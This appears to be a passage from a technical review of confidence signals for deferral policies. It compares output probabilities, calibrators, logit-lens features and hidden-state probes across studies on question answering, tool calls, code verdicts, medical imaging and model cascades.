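The comparison between the two trained heads is the most important one for the claim about hidden states. Both heads should use the same kind of classifier and the same token positions. Even then, results at the last layer need careful interpretation, because a language model's full logits almost determine its last hidden state. If the probe does better there, the information may just be easier to learn from the hidden state, or the other head may have had too few logits. Gupta and colleagues came close to this design by adding hidden states to a rule they had already trained on token probabilities.

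The comparison also needs to account for question difficulty. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of each. A probe that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.74, even though it has no information about the particular answer. Difficulty is good evidence for a deferral policy, but the policy may not need hidden states to estimate it, since the length of the question or a small classifier that reads its text might work just as well.

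One way to control for difficulty is to include features of the question in the baseline. Another is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so the difficulty is identical.

### Reading the intermediate layers as if they were outputs

Two studies apply the network's output layer to its earlier hidden states, a technique called the logit lens. This gives, for each layer, the logits the network would have produced if it had stopped there. Suppose a model gives answer B a final probability of 0.8 on two questions. On the first, B led from the middle of the network onwards, while on the second, C led until the last two layers. The second answer may be less reliable because B took the lead so late, but the final score doesn't reflect this difference.

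Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, used these intermediate probabilities in a cascade from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the 70-billion-parameter version. For each multiple-choice question, they recorded the small model's probability for every option at every layer. They then used a random forest to predict whether deferral would help, meaning that the small model was wrong and the large one right.

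Their full method also estimates, without running the large model, how well it will do. A separate language model with 86 million parameters reads the question and predicts the large model's accuracy on questions of that kind. The forest receives this prediction along with the small model's probabilities.

The table compares the methods by average accuracy over all deferral rates, in percentage points above random deferral. The last column gives the deferral rate at which the full method matched the accuracy of maximum softmax probability at 20% deferral.

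| Dataset | Maximum softmax probability | All layers | All layers and estimate for large model | Deferral rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 14.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 14.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 8.6% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 12.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.8 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 17.8% |

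The intermediate layers improved on the maximum softmax probability on all five datasets. The biggest saving was on BoolQ, where the full method deferred 15.1% of questions to match the accuracy of the maximum softmax probability at 40%. That is 62% fewer deferrals. Warren and Dras estimate the saving in total cost at 42.5%, which is smaller because the small model still answers every question. (Their introduction gives 42.5% as the reduction in deferrals.)

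The estimate of whether the large model would be right, made from the question alone, helped most on MMLU, where its AUROC was 0.72. On the other four datasets, its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58, close to chance.

Warren and Dras didn't train the same forest on the final layer's probabilities alone, so some of the gain in the "all layers" column could come from the final outputs. On BoolQ, a forest trained only on those probabilities might learn that the model's confident "yes" answers are less reliable than its equally confident "no" answers, a difference that the maximum softmax probability doesn't capture. On multiple-choice questions, it might learn that the model is biased towards one answer letter. Jitkrittum and colleagues' learned rules had already improved deferral using only the full softmax vector.

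*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to tool calls, the commands a language model writes to operate other software. Its estimator decodes a draft of the whole call from each intermediate layer and measures how similar each draft is to the final call. A classifier combines these similarities with the raw confidence, the product of the relevant tokens' probabilities. The tests covered three Llama 3 models, 50 tools and 750 requests, with 1,500 labelled requests for training.

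They measured the utility of a policy that makes the call only when confidence is high enough. A correct call scores 1, declining to call scores 0, and a wrong call incurs a penalty. If the penalty is 9, the policy should make the call only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right; if the penalty is 1, the threshold is 50%. The table gives the average utility per request across all thresholds. "Layers" means the similarities between the drafts and the final call.

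| Classifier | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression, confidence only | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| Logistic regression, confidence only | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| Logistic regression, confidence and layers | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Random forest, confidence only | 0.003 | −0.012 | 0.010 |
| Random forest, layers only | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Random forest, confidence and layers | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.095 |

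Comparing only the random forest rows would greatly exaggerate the value of the layers. With Llama 3 8B, adding the layers raises the forest's utility from 0.003 to 0.144, but mostly because the forest handles a single number badly. Logistic regression on confidence alone is a better baseline, with a utility of 0.120. The layers still add 0.024 to 0.040 to that, so supervision doesn't explain the whole gain.

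With Llama 3 8B and a penalty of 1 for each wrong call, the forest with all its features scores 0.100 per request, and logistic regression on confidence alone scores 0.035. Over 100 requests, correct calls outnumber wrong ones by 10 with the forest and by 3.5 with logistic regression. When the penalty is 9, the forest scores 0.024 per request and logistic regression scores 0, the same as never making a call.

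The product of the final token probabilities depends on the length of the call and can't show which token was doubtful. Subramani and colleagues tried the lowest token probability instead and saw little difference, but they didn't train a classifier on several such summaries together. They also didn't control for how hard each tool is to use. The similarities might partly identify the tool, and the forest lost its advantage over recalibrated confidence when it had no training examples for a tool.

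### Reading the activations directly

The logit lens reduces each layer to a few numbers related to the model's possible outputs. A probe on the activations can also use directions with no obvious connection to any word.

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and trained a random forest on these averages. They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three tasks: multiple-choice questions from MMLU, tool calls from the APIGen dataset, and one-sentence summaries of scientific papers from SciTLDR. The baselines were the raw confidence (again the product of token probabilities) and calibrators trained on it.

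Their measure rewards trusting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. At risk level u, a policy trusts answers with a confidence above u and rejects the rest. Trusting a right answer earns 1 − u, and rejecting a wrong one earns u. The score is the total earned as a share of the best possible total, averaged over all values of u. A useless estimator can still score quite well. If a model is right half the time and the estimator always outputs 0.5, the score is 0.75.

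| Estimator | MMLU | APIGen | SciTLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Histogram calibrator | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Kernel calibrator | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Forest on one late layer | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Forest on 20 components from every layer | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Calibration alone accounts for much of the improvement over raw confidence. On APIGen, it raises the score from 0.53 to 0.78, and activations add another 0.10. On MMLU, calibration adds 0.07 and activations another 0.04. On the summaries, nearly all the improvement comes from calibration. The pattern is similar for a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. On APIGen, the best activation-based forest scores 0.872 and the best calibrator 0.820. On SciTLDR, they score 0.785 and 0.781.

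The "one late layer" row shows the best layer from the last third of the network, so picking the best one may have raised its score. The last row combines all the layers and scores about as well, which suggests that this choice explains little of the gain.

The forests also received the raw confidence as a feature, so the table shows what activations add to that one number. ACUTE's comparison has no baseline forest trained on many output features, so it doesn't show what activations would add to one. Such a baseline could use the probabilities of all four options on MMLU, and the length of the call and several quantiles of its token probabilities on APIGen.

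Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, used activations to estimate confidence in the answers of a customer-support system at Capital One, an American bank. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model along with the question. If confidence in an answer is too low, the system withholds that answer from the support agent.

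After Llama 3.1 8B writes an answer, the system runs the question, passages and answer through the model again. It takes the hidden states for the answer's tokens from one layer and feeds them, in order, to an LSTM, a small network designed for sequences. Huang and colleagues trained this network on answers that the bank's subject experts had checked.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Vectara's checker, which compares the answer with the passages | 0.590 |
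| The same checker, fine-tuned | 0.634 |
| Score based on logits | 0.663 |
| LSTM on hidden states | 0.741 |
| LSTM on hidden states, with an extra calibration term in training | 0.772 |

The calibration term penalises the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each training batch. It raised the AUROC by 0.031, so part of the total 0.109 gain over the logits score came from this change in training, not from the source of the information.

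When the system answered every question, 90% of its answers were right. With a threshold of 0.5, it withheld 29.9% of answers, and 95% of the rest were right. Out of 100 answers, that threshold withholds about 23 right ones and leaves about 3.5 of the original 10 errors. A threshold of 0.1 withholds 14.4% of answers and leaves about five errors. Withholding the first 14 answers therefore removes about half the errors, and withholding the next 15 or so removes only one or two more.

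Huang and colleagues chose activations because the step from hidden states to token probabilities compresses the model's internal representation. But most of the information is lost after that step, when only one probability per token or one score per answer is kept. The study lacks a comparison with an LSTM trained on the token probabilities in the same order, ideally with several top logits at each position. The fine-tuned checker partly controls for supervision, but it reads text rather than the model's probabilities. The data are private, so outside researchers can't run the missing comparison on them.

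### Adding question difficulty to the baseline

Kazei tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the question alone. The study uses 784 factual questions about science, history, culture and cinema, including some about obscure facts and some about events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 47.3% of the questions about earlier events and 19.5% of those about later events. A probe could therefore predict many errors just by detecting a recent date.

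The probe uses the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model writes anything. Kazei compared it with four classifiers trained on features of the question, such as its words, length, subject and expected difficulty. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe for Qwen3-1.7B minus the accuracy of the best of these classifiers.

| Questions | Advantage of hidden states |
|---|---|
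| All | +2.4 points |
| About events before the training cutoff | +3.0 points |
| About obscure events before the cutoff | −2.5 points |

The results varied by 3.1 to 6.3 points between splits of the data, so none of these differences is clear evidence that the hidden states help. The same model's hidden states did help predict whether it would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer, with an advantage of 7.4 points. A probe can therefore detect what the model is about to do without being much good at detecting whether an attempted answer will be right.

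Hidden states' advantage in predicting correctness isn't small for every model. With Llama 3.2 3B, they were 21 to 25 points more accurate than question features on two other sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. That was 5.7 times Qwen's advantage on PopQA and 2.2 times on TriviaQA. Using a larger Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, changed the advantage by less than 2 points, so size is unlikely to explain the difference between Llama and Qwen.

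Post-training may explain part of the difference. Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent step in the reports on Qwen3 or Gemma. But about 83% of Llama's advantage remained after Kazei excluded refusals from the evaluation, so the probe was not mainly detecting refusals.

These margins compare hidden states with the question, not with the model's outputs. The model computes the logits for the first word of the answer in one step from the final hidden state at the end of the question. A head trained on those logits might therefore recover much of Llama's advantage. Testing one would show whether a policy needs hidden states to get that advantage.

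Kirin controlled for difficulty later, after the model had started to reason. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, is a looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters. It runs the same 48 layers four times for each token, so the probe can read each layer after every loop. The questions are logic puzzles with a few facts and rules, and the model has to say whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

The probe takes as input the hidden states averaged over the question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin kept only responses that had not stated an answer by that point, so the probe had to predict the outcome rather than check a finished answer. The table gives AUROCs on held-out questions. Token confidence refers to the average and lowest log-probabilities of the 48 tokens.

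| Test | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Gain over baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set, token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set, token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

Once the baseline includes features of the question, it predicts errors about as well as the hidden states do. Combining the two may still improve prediction, but the interval for the gain includes zero. This result depends on how Kirin divided the questions for cross-validation. Across 31 divisions, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16.

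The baseline may be stronger than one a real policy could use, because its question features include which option is correct. Kirin added this because the hidden states already contain information about the correct option. A real policy wouldn't have this feature for new questions, so hidden states might add more in practice than the last row suggests.

The difference between the last two rows also has a technical cause. In the first two tests, Kirin used PCA to compress 24,576 hidden-state numbers and a few output numbers together, which gave the output numbers almost no weight. This is why "both" has the same AUROC as hidden states alone. In the last test, Kirin compressed only the hidden states and added the other features afterwards. The same problem can arise in any study that combines a few logits with thousands of activations.

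Another useful control is a model trained to predict correctness from the visible text. Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model, to do this from the question and the same 48 tokens. On the first set, DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.770, slightly above the probe's 0.758, but this result depended on how the responses were labelled. When Kirin labelled each response by its first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777.

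### Two answers to the same question

Comparing answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation. In Kirin's second set, each of 73 held-out pairs had one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The probe gave the right answer a higher score in 74% of pairs, with a 95% interval of 64% to 83%. A baseline combining token confidence and question features did so in 52%, close to chance. The hidden states therefore contained some information specific to the attempt, which this baseline lacked.

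Much of that information was also in the text. A classifier that only counts words in the question and the first 48 tokens chose the right answer in 75% of the same pairs. The probe and the word counts may both have detected that the model was about to answer too soon. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier than the right one 78% of the time. The probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came earlier, but in only 52% of the others.

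The result has not carried over clearly to other tests. On school mathematics problems, the probe chose the right answer in 53% of pairs (interval 45% to 61%). On the logic puzzles with a closely related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it chose the right answer in 57% of pairs (interval 46% to 67%). Both intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance, but they are too wide to rule out a useful signal.

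Kirin's tests come closest to the fair standard because they include trained baselines, question features, text readers and pairs of answers, but they lack a head trained on many logits. The average and lowest log-probabilities of 48 tokens omit most of the information in the model's outputs, including the probabilities of the tokens it did not choose.

The value of the probe also depends on when the policy has to decide. In a separate test, Kirin gave a probe all the reasoning up to the line with the final answer. At 70% coverage, selective accuracy was 92.6% with hidden states and 88.4% with a classifier trained only on length and token probabilities. The reasoning often already contained the conclusion, which is not a problem for a policy that decides after the model has finished.

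If the system has already generated four answers, the early probe adds almost nothing. Kirin's baseline used the number of matching answers, their length and token probabilities, and the question features. Adding the early probe to this baseline changed the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage by less than 0.001 on both the logic puzzles and the mathematics problems. An early probe is therefore most useful when finishing several answers is impractical.

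Even so, the probe may detect some of the repeated errors that agreement misses. Among 1,855 logic answers that matched every other readable answer to the same question, 36 were wrong. The early probe separated these errors from the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.69. The interval, 0.60 to 0.77, is wide because there were few errors.

### What each signal requires

A designer may have little choice about which signal to use. A probe needs the model's activations, which most commercial services don't return. If a service returns the top 20 logits for each token, the designer could train a rule on them, but if it returns only text, the policy can use only agreement between answers, stated confidence or a separate reader.

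The number of labels needed varies a lot. With Gemma 3 12B on tool calls, ACUTE's activation-based forests did better with 25 labelled examples than the calibrators with 1,000. In the MICE tests with Llama 3 8B, a kernel calibrator was best with small training sets, and the random forest needed about 300 examples to outperform it. The designer also needs to collect new labels after changing the model, because the new model makes different mistakes and usually represents information differently.

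The classifier adds very little time if the system saves the activations as it generates the answer. In one ACUTE test, generating an answer took 15.75 seconds on average and running the trained forest took 0.00007 seconds. Capital One's system doesn't save the activations, so it needs a second pass through the model. That pass took 206 milliseconds on average with all 32 layers and 127 milliseconds when it stopped at layer 16, with no loss of precision.

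In the table, "for the threshold only" means that the signal can rank answers without labels, but the designer needs some labels to set a threshold for a target error rate.

| Signal | Access | Labelled data | Extra computation for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability or margin | The top one or two probabilities | For the threshold only | None |
| Sum, average or quantile of token log-probabilities | The log-probability of each generated token | For the threshold only | None |
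| Recalibrated score | The original score | Tens to hundreds of answers | Negligible |
| Rule trained on many logits | Several top logits for each token, or the weights | Hundreds to thousands of answers | Negligible |
| Stated confidence | Text | For the threshold only | A few tokens or a short call |
| Agreement between samples | Text | For the threshold only | A full generation for each extra sample |
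| Trained reader of the text | Text | Enough answers to fine-tune the reader | One pass through the reader |
| Estimate of a larger model's accuracy | The question, and the larger model's answers to past questions | Past answers from the larger model | One pass through a small model |
| Drafts from intermediate layers | The weights | Hundreds of answers | The output layer applied at every layer, and a model to compare the drafts |
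| Probe on hidden states | The weights, or a service that returns activations | Tens to thousands of answers | Negligible if the system saves activations, otherwise a second pass |

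## Tests on shifted data and in applied tasks

Most of the comparisons so far tested a signal on the same kind of data used to fit it. A deployed policy also has to handle images from new cameras, new programming languages and new kinds of question. Such shifts can degrade both output scores and hidden-state probes. In applied tasks, the result also depends on what the expert does with the deferred cases.

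### How a shift harms each signal

A network can be confident on inputs unlike anything in its training data, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was on random noise. If an unusual image makes the numbers in the hidden state larger, the gaps between the logits also widen. Suppose a classifier outputs logits of 2 and 0 for an X-ray, giving a confidence of 0.88. If a new scanner with stronger contrast doubles every number in the hidden state, the logits become 4 and 0 and the confidence rises to 0.98, even though the evidence is no better.

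A probe or learned deferral rule learns from past errors, so it can also rely on anything that happened to accompany them. Suppose half of a hospital's scans come from a portable machine, and the classifier is wrong on 20% of those and 5% of the rest. A probe that only recognises the portable machine has an AUROC of 0.67. At a second hospital, where the portable machine is the newer one and the error rates are reversed, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.33 and first defers the scans on which the classifier is more reliable.

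The maximum softmax probability has no weights fitted to past errors, so it can't fail in quite this way, though the classifier itself may have learned shortcuts. A shift doesn't always favour the simpler score, however. In the CIFAR-100 test with rare classes, a learned rule gained from the shift because it could learn which classes to defer.

### Glaucoma screening with learned and unlearned rules

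*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) tests whether uncertainty estimates withstand a shift in the data better than learned deferral rules do. The paper uses AIROGS, a set of 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which show glaucoma. Every method uses a ResNet50 network.

Five methods deferred the images with the highest uncertainty. One used the softmax output directly, treating values near 0.5 as uncertain. The other four, which used the variance of ten softmax outputs, were an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG and a Bayesian neural network. SWAG fitted a distribution to the weights that the network passed through during training, while the Bayesian neural network learned a distribution over its weights during training. Both then drew ten sets of weights from their distributions.

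The two learned rules added a "defer" output. In the one-stage rule, this output was trained together with the classifier, using the loss −α ln p(y) − (1 − α) ln[p(y) + p(defer)]. The second term is small if the network puts its probability on either the true label or "defer", so a lower α encourages deferral. The two-stage rule was a small network that took an ensemble's softmax outputs and two entropy measures as input.

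The table shows how well each method detected glaucoma before any deferral. The AUC is the chance that an image with glaucoma gets a higher glaucoma score than a healthy one. The last column gives results on Chákṣu, a set of images from a camera that took none of the images in AIROGS.

| Method | AUC, AIROGS | Glaucoma images recognised, AIROGS | AUC, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.810 | 53.2% | 0.411 |
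| Ensemble | 0.852 | 49.4% | 0.532 |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 70.5% | 0.583 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.827 | 64.6% | 0.575 |
| Bayesian network | 0.799 | 39.0% | 0.606 |
| One-stage learned rule | 0.836 | 64.3% | 0.567 |
| Two-stage learned rule | 0.818 | 44.2% | 0.569 |

Wundram and Baumgartner scored each deferral policy by the balanced accuracy on the images it kept, which is the average of the accuracies on glaucoma and healthy images. On familiar images, balanced accuracy rose with the deferral rate for softmax, SWAG and the Bayesian network. For both learned rules it rose at first and then fell, from about 15% deferral for one and about 40% for the other. For Monte Carlo dropout it fell throughout.

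Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the test images or added noise. Blur changed little for most methods. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as expected. The two-stage rule lost accuracy at every deferral rate, and a setting meant to encourage deferral in the one-stage rule sometimes reduced it. The plain softmax score worked better than the learned rules on familiar and blurred images, but it also did not behave as expected on noisy ones.

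Every method performed close to chance on images from the new camera, too poorly for any deferral policy to help. Wundram and Baumgartner judged that measuring deferral on these images would be meaningless. Results on familiar images with small artificial changes may therefore be a poor guide to performance after a change of equipment.

The study also found that the two-stage rule mostly deferred images with glaucoma, which Wundram and Baumgartner call an unwanted shortcut. They infer from the falling balanced accuracy that the rule deferred images regardless of whether the classifier was right. This doesn't follow, because balanced accuracy was calculated only on the kept images. Suppose 300 of 10,000 images show glaucoma, and a classifier recognises 133 of them and is right on 98.1% of the healthy ones. A policy defers 160 glaucoma images, 60 of which the classifier had missed. More than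 a third of the deferred images are errors, compared with 3.5% of all images, so the policy catches errors at about ten times the rate of random deferral. Yet balanced accuracy on the kept images falls from 71% to 61%, because the classifier missed most of the remaining glaucoma images.

The design also put the learned rules at a disadvantage. Neither rule learned from an expert's answers, so neither could use the main strength of learning to defer. Wundram and Baumgartner also trained ten versions of each rule with different costs to get different deferral rates, and small changes in cost changed the rate a lot. Rules such as Diff-01 avoid this because they produce a score, so the designer can change the rate just by moving a threshold. The results are evidence against two rules on one dataset, and they provide little evidence about hidden states because the two-stage rule read only final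 outputs.

### Judging code after a change of language or benchmark

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) report a more direct test. They had two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then give each one a one-word verdict, "Yes" or "No". They ran the programs' tests only to get labels. The models judged poorly, with balanced accuracies of 57% to 74%, so it would be useful to know which verdicts to trust.

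Campos and colleagues tested two kinds of shift. For the language shift, they fitted a predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on programs in another, with different problems. For the benchmark shift, they fitted it on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition puzzles, and tested it on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries, or did the reverse.

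The study compared four ways to predict whether a verdict was right. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its verdict. The probe is a logistic regression on one layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt. The other two methods are causal and identify the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict, in the hope that this part is less likely to reflect a quirk of the training set.

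To find this part, Campos and colleagues ran the model on two programs, a base and a source, and replaced part of the base's hidden state:

new state = h(base) + RRᵀ[h(source) − h(base)]

The matrix R picks out six directions in the hidden state. R was trained so that copying the source's coordinates along these directions into the base run, while leaving the rest of its hidden state the same, would make the base run end with the source's verdict. The value probe is a logistic regression on the six coordinates, and its score is its certainty, whichever verdict it predicts. Counterfactual simulation copies a program's coordinates into 16 fixed runs and measures how consistently those runs end with that program's verdict.

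The table gives the AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. "LCB" and "BCB" are the two benchmarks, and the arrows point from the training data to the test data.

| Model and predictor | Same language | New language | LCB | BCB → LCB | BCB | LCB → BCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.555 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.639 | 0.480 |
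| Qwen3-Coder, counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.680 | 0.560 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3-Coder, value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.740 | 0.695 | 0.579 | 0.485 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.569 | 0.544 | 0.597 | 0.598 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.829 | 0.476 | 0.507 | 0.478 |
| gpt-oss, counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.779 | 0.556 | 0.601 | 0.572 |
| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.695 | 0.605 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

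Confidence ranked verdicts almost as well under either shift as it did without one, but it ranked them poorly to begin with. In a new language, the hidden-state methods still ranked verdicts better than confidence did, though the ordinary probe's lead with Qwen3-Coder shrank from 0.117 to 0.025. The value probe kept more of its lead there and beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). With gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best non-causal one.

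When tested on a different benchmark from the one it was trained on, the ordinary probe was close to chance in both directions with both models. The published pass and acceptance rates suggest that the probe may have mostly learned to separate the model's "Yes" verdicts from its "No" verdicts. On LiveCodeBench, 80.4% of gpt-oss's programs passed their tests, but the model accepted only 44.6%. Together with its balanced accuracy, these figures imply that about 89% of its "Yes" verdicts were right, but only 27% of its "No" verdicts. A rule that trusts every "Yes" more than every "No" would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.81, almost as high as the probe's 0.829. On BigCodeBench, where the model's bias was different, the same rule would score about 0.48, close to the probe's score after the change of benchmark.

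This doesn't prove that the probe learned the rule, but it shows how much a trained predictor could gain from one word of output, the verdict. The raw confidence can't benefit, because it is the probability of whichever verdict the model chose. A small predictor trained on the verdict and its probability might have gained much of the probe's advantage with gpt-oss, but Campos and colleagues didn't test one.

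The value probe's score ignores which verdict the coordinates indicate, so the bias towards one verdict doesn't explain its result with Qwen3-Coder. The choice of directions also mattered. In a new language, value probes on random sets of six directions had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.61, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned directions at the same layer.

The second target was whether the program itself was correct, and the confidence score for this was the probability of "Yes". Campos and colleagues added LAT, which finds the main direction in which the hidden states of passing and failing programs differ.

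| Model and predictor | Same language | New language | LCB | BCB → LCB | BCB | LCB → BCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.648 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3-Coder, LAT | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.731 | 0.590 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-Coder, counterfactual simulation | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.839 | 0.813 | 0.635 | 0.644 |
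| Qwen3-Coder, value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.838 | 0.815 | 0.664 | 0.642 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.793 | 0.690 | 0.649 | 0.575 |
| gpt-oss, LAT | 0.760 | 0.666 | 0.767 | 0.676 | 0.608 | 0.618 |
| gpt-oss, counterfactual simulation | 0.820 | 0.710 | 0.780 | 0.724 | 0.652 | 0.647 |
| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.846 | 0.666 | 0.803 | 0.712 | 0.652 | 0.638 |

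Confidence was a strong baseline on shifted data. When the language was new, LAT and the two causal methods still scored about 0.05 higher than confidence with Qwen3-Coder, but no trained method scored significantly higher with gpt-oss. When the benchmark changed, no method clearly beat confidence.

Much of the signal in these predictors came from the difficulty of the problem. With Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem, before the model had written any code, had an AUROC of 0.891 in the same language, compared with 0.886 for the probe that was also given the program. When Campos and colleagues compared right and wrong programs for the same problem in a new language, every method's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.64. A policy could use such scores to decide which problems need testing, but they are poor for choosing which of several programs to keep.

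EigenScore, which uses hidden states to measure how much several generated solutions agree, needs no training, but it didn't solve the problem of shifted data. Its predictions of whether Qwen3-Coder would solve a LiveCodeBench problem were at chance, with an AUROC of 0.504, compared with 0.877 for confidence.

### A poor score or a poor expert

Two tests from October 2026 measured deferral to a second model, and neither found a gain, though for different reasons. In the first, *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) used small models to choose commands in the video game Doom, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. The test has 600 questions, and an answer counts as right if it agrees with a rule-based program that labels each situation. The second model, or expert, was Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model that reasons before answering and was right on 69% of the questions.

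| First model | Accuracy alone | AUROC of its confidence | Accuracy with 30% deferred | Gain over random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Laya-v3, trained on the game | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.72 | +0.11 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Strands Decider | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
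| doomGemma, trained on the game | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | +0.03 |

The first five models are about equally accurate, so the differences in gain come mostly from how well their confidence ranks their answers. With the base version of Laya, the system nearly reached the 0.76 it would get by picking out the mistakes perfectly. With Kev 9B and Strands Decider, deferring by confidence was no better than deferring at random, even though the expert was more accurate than either model. The rank correlation between AUROC and gain was 0.87 across nine models not trained on the game, each tested with two orders of the answer options.

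Laya's confidence mostly reflected the kind of situation. The model was right on 98% of the questions where it should fight and on none where it should head for the exit, and its confidence was high for the first kind and low for the second. Among questions with the same correct type of command, its AUROC was only 0.52. Kev 9B and Strands Decider had AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.77 within types, but their confidence was little help in identifying the types they handled badly. Because accuracy varied so much between types, confidence that distinguished between types was more useful than confidence that distinguished right from wrong answers within a type.

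The 0.15 gain is somewhat too high, because Bailo picked the model and the deferral rate on the same questions used to measure the gain. Choosing them on half of the games and measuring on the other half gave an average gain of 0.13, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.18. Shuffling the answer options reduced Laya's gain at 30% deferral to 0.07, so its confidence scores were useful partly because of the order of the options.

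The expert also has to be fast enough. The game requires a decision every half second, and the reasoning model writes a median of 1,300 tokens per answer, so it couldn't make 30% of the decisions in live play. Bailo therefore called it only after certain events and used its plans to guide several decisions. The agent didn't reach the exit in any of the 33 games, and it covered as much of the map when a fixed command to explore replaced the reasoning model.

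DoomGemma is an exception to the pattern in the table. Its confidence ranks answers about as well as Laya-v3's, but deferring 30% of its decisions lowers accuracy from 0.86 to 0.84 because the expert is less accurate than doomGemma.

The second test examines this case in more detail. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to read reports of medical trials. Given a treatment, comparator and outcome, the model classifies the outcome as significantly increased, significantly decreased or not significantly different. It answered 92.7% of 1,218 test questions correctly. The receiving model, Gemma 4 31B, is much larger but had no training on the task, and it answered 87.5% correctly.

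| Share deferred | Lowest confidence first | Learned rule | Random | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.922 | 0.957 |
| 20% | 0.917 | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.957 |
| 30% | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.957 |
| 50% | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.901 | 0.957 |

Deferring 10% of the questions gave eight more right answers out of 1,218, which Li does not claim as an improvement. At higher deferral rates, the system was less accurate than the small model alone, and at 30% and 50%, deferring by confidence score did worse than deferring at random. Li released the model with deferral turned off, having decided to do so before training it because deferral had not helped an earlier version.

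Most of the small model's errors (64 of 89) were among the 243 answers with the lowest confidence, so its confidence score did not cause the drop in accuracy. But Li's figures imply that Gemma answered only 167 of those 243 questions correctly, while the small model answered 179 correctly. The same questions were hard for both models, so sending them to Gemma added more errors than it removed. Sending them to a reviewer who was always right would have raised accuracy to 0.979.

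Deferring could have corrected the small model's answer on only 37 questions, while on 100 others the small model was right and the large one wrong. Li trained a rule to predict when deferral would help, but it did no better than confidence, which is unsurprising with so few useful examples to learn from. Each question also took about eight times as much computing with Gemma.

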